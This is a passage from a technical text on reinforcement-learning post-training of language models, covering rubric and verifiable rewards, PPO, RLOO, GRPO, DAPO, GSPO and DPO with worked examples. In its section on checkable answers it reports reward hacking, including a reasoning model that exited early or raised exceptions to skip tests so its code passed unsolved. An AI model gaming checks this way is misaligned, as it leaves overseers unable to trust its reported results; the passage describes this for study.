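One experiment used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a 7-billion-parameter model, then tested it on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained on grades from an AI judge that had no rubric or reference answer. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric that a model had written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. When the rubrics were model-written from reference answers,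 the score was 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% achieved with physicians' rubrics.

Other parts of the design mattered less than expected. In a separate set of runs, the score was 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% with them. Removing the pitfalls changed nothing, perhaps because a model is poor at predicting which errors a policy will make. A generic checklist used for every prompt performed poorly. HealthBench also grades by rubric, and the model that supplied the training rewards also judged the main results, so the scores may overstate the improvement a patient or doctor would notice. But on a multiple-choice science test, which needs no judgement of quality, policies trained on science rubrics scored up to 7% higher in relative terms than those trained on unaided grades.

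### Answers that a program can check

Gunjal and colleagues note that a rubric with only one criterion, correctness, amounts to a verifiable reward. Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's 2024 open post-training recipe, used this kind of reward for mathematics problems with known answers and for instructions that a program can test, such as a required number of paragraphs. A correct response earned 10 points and any other earned none. For its 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared final answers with known solutions and ran code against tests. It gave equal weight to a format reward, which the model earned by putting its reasoning between set markers.

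DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in this part of training because it expected the policy to exploit them. A correctness check does not reward length, flattery or a confident tone. It also works on responses unlike any seen before, where Gao and colleagues think learned reward models fail most. A correct answer already receives the maximum reward, so making it more extreme does not increase the reward.

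Because a check gives every correct response the same reward, it does not train the model to prefer one correct response over another. In the exact solution to the shared objective from the first section, the probability of every correct response to a prompt is multiplied by the same factor. If a friendly correct explanation was twice as likely as a curt one before training, it is still twice as likely in that solution. Sound reasoning also gains no advantage over a flawed argument that happens to reach the right number. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds rubrics to mathematical rewards to penalise such arguments.

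A policy can also satisfy the check without doing the task. If a prompt asks for a poem that uses "river" three times and the program only counts words, "river river river" passes. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned during training to exit a program before all the tests had run and to skip tests by raising an exception, so its code passed without solving the problem. People have to write tests that cover what they want, then watch for loopholes the policy finds.

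### What still rests on preferences

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that verifiable rewards need a known correct answer to check against. An apology to a customer or advice on a difficult conversation has no such answer. Published post-training recipes from 2025 still relied on learned or model-based judgements for tone, helpfulness on open questions and the handling of harmful requests.

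DeepSeek-R1's final training stage kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from preference pairs judged by another DeepSeek model, and the safety model learned from responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Alibaba's Qwen3 combined rules with a judge that had reference answers. For prompts without reference answers, it used a reward model trained on human preferences. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI first trained a judge model on preference data, then used it with rubrics to compare responses to open-ended prompts.

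Rubrics have since taken over some of this work. Lambert describes them as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers. The 2026 survey reports that using rubric rewards for open questions and answer checks for closed ones worked better than either method alone. Human preferences still influence such systems, but often indirectly, through the data used to train the judge.

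*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes AI feedback as generally more consistent than human feedback and better suited to well-defined tasks, with people better at subtle or subjective ones. Developers can combine the two in one dataset. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues built a router that decides whether a person or a language model should label each pair, which improved label quality.

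The main objection is that a policy can inherit its AI judge's biases and amplify them, with no new human judgements to reveal the error. Lee and colleagues raise this concern despite their favourable results. For medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating the labels of trained human experts as the gold standard.

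## Online reinforcement learning: PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Reward models, AI judges and programs that check answers all score responses. An online reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy's weights using the scores of responses that the policy has just generated.

### The policy gradient

The algorithms in this section share one procedure. The policy writes some responses and each receives a reward. The algorithm then makes responses that scored above a baseline more likely and those that scored below it less likely. For a response y to a prompt x, the change to the weights θ is

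Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x), where A = R(x, y) − b

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely. The advantage A = R − b is the reward minus the baseline. Its magnitude scales the step, and its sign determines whether the step makes the response more or less likely. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the update pushes the probability of every token in the response in the same direction.

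To see why the baseline helps, suppose every response to a prompt scores either 10 or 11. Without a baseline, each sampled response gets a strong push upwards, and the better ones get a push only 10% stronger. The policy would still improve on average, but in any one batch the luck of which responses came up would matter far more than their quality. With b = 10.5, the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the standard proof that subtracting a baseline does not bias the update. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient averages to zero over the policy's own responses:

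Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The gradient of a response's log-probability averages to zero over responses sampled from the model, and it still does when multiplied by any number that does not depend on the response. According to Lambert, the algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of updates.

### One step of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO at OpenAI for simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, one step runs as follows:

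1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the software records the probability of every token.
2. The reward model reads each finished response and gives it a score, which counts as a reward for the last token.
3. Each token's reward is reduced by β · log(π / π_ref), its share of the KL penalty.
4. A value model predicts, at each point in the response, how much reward is still to come. The algorithm compares these predictions with the actual rewards to give each token an advantage.
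5. The algorithm makes several updates to the policy on this batch, with a limit on how much each token can gain from them. It also trains the value model to predict better.

Suppose a response of three tokens scores 1.0, β is 0.1, and the log ratios between the policy and the reference model are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0. The penalties leave the tokens with rewards of −0.05, 0.02 and 0.90. With some invented predictions from the value model, the advantages are:

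| Token | Reward | Predicted reward to come, before the token | Advantage (λ = 1) | Advantage (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The setting λ comes from generalised advantage estimation. At λ = 1, the algorithm adds up all the rewards from a token onwards and subtracts the value model's prediction. At λ = 0, it uses only the token's own reward and the change in the prediction, so the second token gets a negative advantage because the prediction is lower after it than before. Values in between mix the two calculations. A low λ reduces noise and can separate good tokens from bad ones within a response, but it depends heavily on the value model being accurate.

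For each token, the update in step 5 maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the importance ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, consider a token that had a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage. The objective grows until the probability reaches 0.12. Beyond that it is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. With a negative advantage, the gradient vanishes below 0.08. Taking the minimum keeps the limit one-sided. If updates to other tokens have pushed a good token down to 0.05, its gradient still pulls it back up.

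On the first update every ratio is 1, so the clip only matters when the algorithm uses a batch more than once. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Reusing batches without any limit averaged −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74.

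PPO for language models keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. If each has 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 56 gigabytes. Training the policy and the value model requires considerably more memory.

The value model is also hard to train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the reward model normally scores only the last token, while the value model has to be accurate at every token. The value model's targets also shift as the policy changes. In the example above, a prediction of 0.95 before the third token would have given that token an advantage of −0.05, and PPO would have made the token less likely despite the response's good score. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that reliable predictions are even harder to get for longer responses and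 more complex tasks.

### RLOO and the case for less machinery

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that much of PPO addresses problems that don't arise with language models. It proposed returning to REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that is little more than the policy gradient with a simple baseline.

A simulated robot usually starts with random behaviour, and its gradient estimates can be very noisy. A language model has already been through pretraining and SFT, so at each step it puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. The researchers argue that this keeps noise low, so the errors a value model introduces outweigh the benefit of reducing noise further. They tested this by varying λ in PPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Reward was highest at λ = 1, where PPO relies least on the value model, and fell steadily as λ decreased.

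Clipping was rarely active either, affecting less than 5% of the loss on average. Training went about as well without it, and slightly better with the importance ratio removed too.

Ahmadian et al. (2024) also questioned treating each token as a separate action. The reward model scores only complete responses, so REINFORCE can treat the whole response as one action with one reward. They compared REINFORCE, using a running average of past rewards as its baseline, with a token-by-token policy gradient that used a learned baseline. The learned baseline brought no measurable benefit. With GPT-4 as the judge, REINFORCE had a win rate of 70.7% on Reddit summaries, compared with 70.4% for the token-by-token method. On dialogue, the respective rates were 37.9% and 36.4% with one base model, and 55.3% and 52.3% with another.

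A running average has an obvious weakness, which is that it ignores the prompt. On an easy prompt nearly every response beats it, including the poor ones. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead samples k responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

A_i = R_i − average reward of the other k − 1 responses

With four responses per prompt, the win rates rose to 77.9%, 43.7% and 64.1%. The cost is generating four responses instead of one.

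PPO's win rates in the same experiments were 67.6%, 29.2% and 32.0%, but the last figure may reflect a problem with that run more than a weakness of PPO. The resulting policy averaged only 16.5 tokens per response, against 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that something went wrong in training. Ahmadian and colleagues also used no human judges and did not study over-optimisation. Their argument is strongest for the conditions they tested, with a context of 512 tokens and updates that stayed close to on-policy. The importance ratio and the clip became central again in training for long reasoning, which often involves thousands of tokens per response and many updates per batch.

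### GRPO

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath*, its report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Like RLOO, GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their rewards as the baseline, so it needs no value model. Unlike RLOO, it divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose four responses to a prompt earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.255.

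| Reward | Distance from the mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.57 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 | −0.13 |

The RLOO advantages are 4/3 of the distances from the mean. Liu and colleagues show that the factor is G/(G − 1) for a group of G responses. This factor is the same for every response, so it has the same effect as a slightly higher learning rate. Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger change because its effect differs from prompt to prompt.

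GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and puts it into PPO's clipped objective:

maximise (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · KL]

The inner sum runs over the |y_i| tokens of response i, and ρ is the ratio for each token. The KL penalty is now a separate term instead of part of the reward, which keeps the advantage simple. DeepSeek estimated the KL divergence for each token as π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1, which is never negative. If the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, the estimate is 0.19.

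DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question and made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect in that run. Removing the value model leaves three models in memory. Tasks with checkable answers can need fewer, because a program replaces the reward model and many developers drop the KL penalty, which removes the need for a reference model. Liu and colleagues argue that rule-based rewards make the penalty unnecessary.

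GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a long solution fails because of a slip in the last line, GRPO also lowers the probability of every correct step before it. DeepSeek also tried a version in which a different kind of reward model scores each reasoning step, so tokens in one response can have different advantages.

### Growing length and uneven weights

Responses often become longer during this kind of training. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, and its responses grew steadily longer. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO's objective could cause some of this growth by itself, although many readers had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length.

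The cause is the division by |y_i|. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token carries a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favours short ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this account with an experiment on a simpler method, iterative fine-tuning. Models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer responses than models trained only on correct ones.

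Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found the same division in all of them, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

Dividing by the standard deviation scales all responses to a prompt by the same factor, so it changes how much each prompt counts relative to others. In a group of 16 responses with rewards of 0 or 1, if one response is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 and GRPO multiplies each reward's distance from the mean by 4.1. If eight are correct, it multiplies the distances by 2. Very hard and very easy questions therefore count for more than they would without the division, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias.

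Small standard deviations cause a further problem when the reward has several parts. If all four responses are correct and one earns an extra 0.01 for being short, the GRPO advantages are 1.73 for the short response and −0.58 for the other three, the same as if the short one were correct and the others wrong. *EFRame* (2025) warns that secondary rewards can dominate in this way whenever a whole group is right or wrong, and recommends rewards of only 0 or 1 where possible.

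Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, and the sum over tokens is divided by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of each response's own length. In their test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses grew under both methods while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after progress slowed. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, and its accuracy was similar. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends the change when responses get longer but not more accurate.

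Longer responses can have other causes, including harder reasoning and, in RLHF, a reward model that scores long answers higher. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that a small set of easy examples can cause this bias, even when developers have balanced the data.

The case against dividing by the standard deviation is weaker than the case against dividing by length. *Thomson* (2026) kept the division by standard deviation because its training mixture included tasks with very different reward scales, and the tasks with the most variable rewards would otherwise have dominated. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found similar performance when dividing by the group's standard deviation, the whole batch's, or neither. Difficulty can also skew training in ways this division does not explain. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026)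 found that easy problems produced larger gradients than hard ones. Training only on hard problems was much slower, but the resulting model was more likely to find a correct answer within 128 attempts at problems the starting model could not solve.

### Lost diversity and groups without a signal

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy generates. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO quickly reduced its entropy, a measure of how spread out its token probabilities are. The responses in some groups became nearly identical, which left little to compare.

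DAPO attributes part of the loss of entropy during training to the clip. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, while a token with a probability of 0.01 is limited to 0.012. Common tokens can therefore become nearly certain while a promising rare one barely gains probability. DAPO raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets the rare token reach 0.0128. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8, because loosening it would let unlikely tokens disappear. The difference is small in one batch but compounds. A rare token that reached its limit in ten successive batches would go from 0.01 to about 0.06 under the old rule and 0.12 under the new one. In DAPO's runs, the change kept entropy higher and responses more varied.

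A group whose responses all earn the same reward gives no learning signal, since every advantage is zero. This happens more often as the policy improves. If it solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 responses will be entirely correct. The batch then has fewer useful prompts, and its gradient becomes noisier. DAPO discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how the three methods treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO filters out the groups where it is zero.

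*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that refilling the batch requires extra generation. In the DAPO experiments, training with refilling still reached the same accuracy sooner, partly because a few very long responses took up most of the generation time anyway. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) instead trained its coding agents without refilling, keeping the groups that added nothing to the gradient.

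DAPO also averages the loss over all tokens in a group instead of within each response first, so a token in a long response counts as much as one in a short response. Responses that hit the length limit had been another source of noise, because marking a sound argument wrong when it is cut off penalizes the policy for good reasoning. DAPO instead applies a penalty that grows gradually from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480.

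The team added its changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses that were cut off | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + averaging over tokens | 42% |
| + replacing groups with equal rewards | 50% |

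Each gain depends on the changes already in place, so replacing groups (the last row) might not add 8 points on its own. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Even so, the total improvement is large, and Khatri and colleagues describe the asymmetric clip as a widely adopted default.

### Clipping tokens, weights or whole responses

The higher limit was not enough when MiniMax trained the reasoning model described in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), using 16 updates per batch. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark the point where a model reconsiders its approach, but the base model assigned them low probabilities. Their ratios rose sharply on the first update, so clipping excluded them from the remaining updates on that batch.

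Suppose "Wait" goes from a probability of 0.01 to 0.03, so that its ratio is 3. Under GRPO, a token within the limits contributes ρ · A · ∇ log π to the update. With a positive advantage and a ratio of 3, "Wait" is far above the limit and contributes nothing. MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, limits the weight instead of removing the token:

maximise the average of min(ρ, c) · A · log π

CISPO caps the probability ratio ρ at c and treats the result, min(ρ, c), as a constant when computing the gradient. If c is 2, a token such as "Wait" whose ratio exceeds 2 still contributes, with a weight of 2. The cap also limits the weights of tokens with negative advantages, which can grow without bound under PPO and GRPO. However, capping introduces a small bias, and CISPO doesn't stop a token's probability from moving further with each update. In MiniMax's comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO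 matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many training steps.

Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team argue instead that GRPO's token-level importance ratios mostly add noise, which accumulates over long responses. In theory, an importance ratio corrects for samples from an older version of the model when averaged over many draws from the same distribution, but GRPO has only one draw at each position in a response. The team saw training runs collapse, and going back to an earlier checkpoint with new settings did not rescue the runs.

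The problem was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their subnetworks, called experts. In one 48-layer model, about 10% of the experts selected for the same response changed after every update, so token probabilities changed sharply even when the response as a whole was about as likely as before. GRPO only trained properly if the team recorded the original experts and reused them when computing the ratios, which took extra memory and communication.

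Their alternative, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), uses one ratio for the whole response:

s = (π(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/|y|)

Here π_old is the policy that wrote the response, and s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Averaging makes s vary much less than any single ratio, so GSPO needs far narrower clipping limits. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. If "Wait" triples in probability and nothing else changes, s is 1.0011 in a 1,000-token response, so with a positive advantage GSPO drops all 1,000 tokens from the update. In a 3,000-token response, s is 1.00037, which is within the limits, so every token stays. In their experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned faster, and it didn't need to hold the choice of experts fixed.

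It is less certain why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a mixture-of-experts model using a closely related method, with and without the response ratio as a weight, and kept the clip in both runs. The learning curves were almost the same, which suggests that the benefit comes from discarding responses whose ratios are too far from 1. With limits as narrow as Zheng's, most of the remaining weights are so close to 1 that they could hardly affect training.

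According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), GSPO's single ratio for each response hides differences between tokens, and its tight limits can slow learning. For conversations with several turns, Zheng and colleagues offer a variant that allows a different advantage for each token. The original was still in use in 2026, including for *Thomson*, where some rollouts came from a policy five versions old.

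## Direct preference optimisation and its variants

The algorithms in the previous section generate responses throughout training and need a score for each one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived DPO from the RLHF objective and found that it performed at least as well as PPO in experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

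### Deriving the loss

For a single prompt x, the shared objective from the first section is the average, over the policy's responses, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The exact solution given there, written out in full, is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

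r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is at its minimum. That minimum is zero, and it is reached only when π equals π*.

Z(x) is the sum over every possible response that nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by putting the formula for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model, where only the difference between two rewards matters. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

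P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(β log(π*(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(π*(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)))

Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Nobody knows π*, so DPO puts the policy being trained in its place and adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Writing ℓ for the log ratio log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β · (ℓ_c − ℓ_r))

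This is the reward model's loss with β · ℓ, called the implicit reward, as the score. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function can be written as β · ℓ, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the chosen response has a log ratio of +2, meaning the policy is 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write it. The rejected response has a log ratio of −3, so the policy is about one-twentieth as likely as the reference model to write it. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, which gives a margin of 0.5, a predicted probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69.

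Each update changes the weights by

Δθ ∝ β · σ(−margin) · (∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x))

This raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. As in reward model training, pairs with unexpected labels have the most effect. The factor σ(−margin), which weights each pair's update, is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 for the pair above, and 0.62 for a pair with a margin of −0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this factor.

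The reference model should be the model that wrote the responses. Public datasets often contain responses from models a developer does not have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy, but it treats the policy as a table in which every response's probability can change freely. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, identify this as the assumption that fails. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so changing one response's probability also changes others.

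Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number θ. The policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can favour the first response only at the expense of the second, which is the best. Suppose that β = 2, the reference model gives all three equal probability, and every comparison is between the first response and the third. The results are then:

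| | True reward | Reference model | DPO | RLHF with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 2 | 33% | 51% | 23% |
| Second response | 3 | 33% | 19% | 45% |
| Third response | 1 | 33% | 31% | 32% |
| **Average reward** | | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.13 |

DPO correctly learns that the first response beats the third and sets θ = 0.5 to match the labels. That makes the best response less likely and leaves the policy worse than before training. RLHF maximises the average reward over everything the policy writes, so it moves θ the other way. More data would not help DPO here, because the calculation already assumes unlimited labels that follow the true rewards. Comparing the first response with the second would help, so DPO's result depends on which pairs the developer collected.

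Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each training response's implicit reward to account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. A penalty discourages the use of these numbers to fit preferences that the policy could learn. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with AuxDPO on a public preference dataset answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before either form of training.

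RLHF can also be the method with the weaker model. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, was much smaller than its largest policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The methods do equally well if both the policy and the reward model are flexible enough. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and if only the reward model is, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. Either method can win when both models are too limited.

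Shi and colleagues found that RLHF has an advantage over DPO when data is limited and the reward depends on only a few features. If k of d features matter and there are n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model trained to use few features can achieve an error of about (k log d)/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's error is roughly 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. The proof uses a simple linear task, so it doesn't show how large the difference would be for a language model.

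Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, find a different assumption broken, namely that RLHF's best policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The exact solution doesn't guarantee this:

log(π*(y_c | x) / π*(y_r | x)) = log(π_ref(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) + (r_c − r_r) / β

If the reference model is about 3,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, the log ratio is −8. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 adds 0.5/0.1 = 5 to the log ratio. The best policy then has a log ratio of −3, so it is still about 20 times as likely to write the rejected response, although this pair has the same margin and DPO loss as the pair in the worked example.

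Yang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 0.1 and found that the assumption failed for 45.5% of preference pairs. The reward typically shifted the log ratio by much less than 1, while the reference model's log ratios had a standard deviation of 47. Log probabilities add up over tokens, so a difference in response length alone can produce gaps of this size.

From this they conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the assumption holds for every pair, but their proof does not establish that. It shows that pushing a pair's margin beyond the RLHF optimum lowers the DPO loss, which is true of any pair that is always labelled the same way, whether or not the assumption holds. If labels vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and the policy is flexible enough, DPO's optimum is π* even where π* favours the rejected response.

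The experiments support the narrower claim that DPO depends on a good reference model. Yang and colleagues damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20 to 40% of the data. They then measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with a baseline's. DPO scored 15 to 17%, while their variant, which adds a required margin to the loss, scored 24 to 28%. With an undamaged reference and an older judge, DPO scored 25.1% and the variant scored 26.6%.

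### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between two log ratios, which were +2 and −3 in the worked example. Log ratios of −5 and −10 give the same margin and the same loss, but the policy is then about 150 times less likely than the reference model to write the *chosen* response. That probability has to go to other responses, and the loss does not determine which ones.

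Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and reproduced it by training on a single prompt. They gave models a statement and used DPO to train them to prefer one single-word answer to another. When a 1-billion-parameter model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of that probability shifted to "Yes". When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

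The cause is how a language model picks a token. It compares its internal representation of the text with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. DPO moves the representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may favour a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues show that in longer responses, too, the chosen response loses more probability the closer its internal representations are to the rejected one's.

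DPO can undo some of a model's safety training. Razin and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but the model's refusal rate on a test set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the preference pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented this drop more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

However, chosen responses normally lose some probability during training. The reference model has usually trained on them, so they resemble its own output. Averaged over the reference model's output, the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's equals minus a KL divergence, so it falls whenever the policy moves away from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports experiments in which win rates first rose as chosen responses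 became less likely and dropped only after the decline had gone further. A falling probability is therefore a poor warning sign unless the developer also checks which responses are gaining probability.

### Better at ranking, worse at writing

Developers often track the share of held-out preference pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. This accuracy can improve while the policy's own responses get worse. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo et al., 2026) trained a model with DPO on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell.

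He and colleagues attribute this to where each method gets its feedback. DPO learns from human judgements, but only of responses in the dataset, and the policy may no longer produce those responses. RLHF trains on the policy's current responses, but relies on a reward model's estimate of how people would judge them. In their experiments, an RLHF run using GRPO improved in both reward and win rate throughout, although they did not train it long enough to rule out a later decline. At low KL, before its decline began, DPO had a higher win rate than the GRPO run at the same KL.

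The scaling experiments had supported the same conclusion in 2024. They covered three model sizes between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of β and three losses, and used GPT-4 to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Among models of the same size, accuracy on preference pairs had no visible relationship with win rate.

In those experiments, over-optimisation occurred under all three losses, even without a reward model. With a weak KL penalty, most runs performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while larger ones were more resistant.

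Each preference pair gives DPO information about two responses to a prompt and leaves all the others unconstrained. The policy can fit the labels using a simple feature such as length, then apply the same preference to responses that nobody compared. The smaller models relied more on length. A reward model can make the same mistake, but in RLHF a developer can at least compare its scores with new human judgements of the policy's responses. The DPO loss doesn't measure the quality of those responses.

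### Variants of the loss

Most preference pairs carry a single label, so in the data people prefer the chosen response 100% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can fit a 100% preference only with an infinite margin. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the log ratios widens, whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO lacks the restraint that a separately trained reward model had provided, so it can drift towards policies that give one response nearly all the probability.

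**Identity preference optimisation (IPO)** sets a limit on the gap:

loss = (ℓ_c − ℓ_r − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1 the target is 5, which equals the gap in the worked example. IPO would keep the gap at 5 and reduce it if it grew, whereas DPO would continue to widen it.

IPO's formula comes from an objective that replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats one from a fixed comparison policy. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, which have no upper limit, this probability cannot exceed 1, so no preference can overwhelm the KL penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption also lets IPO handle cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

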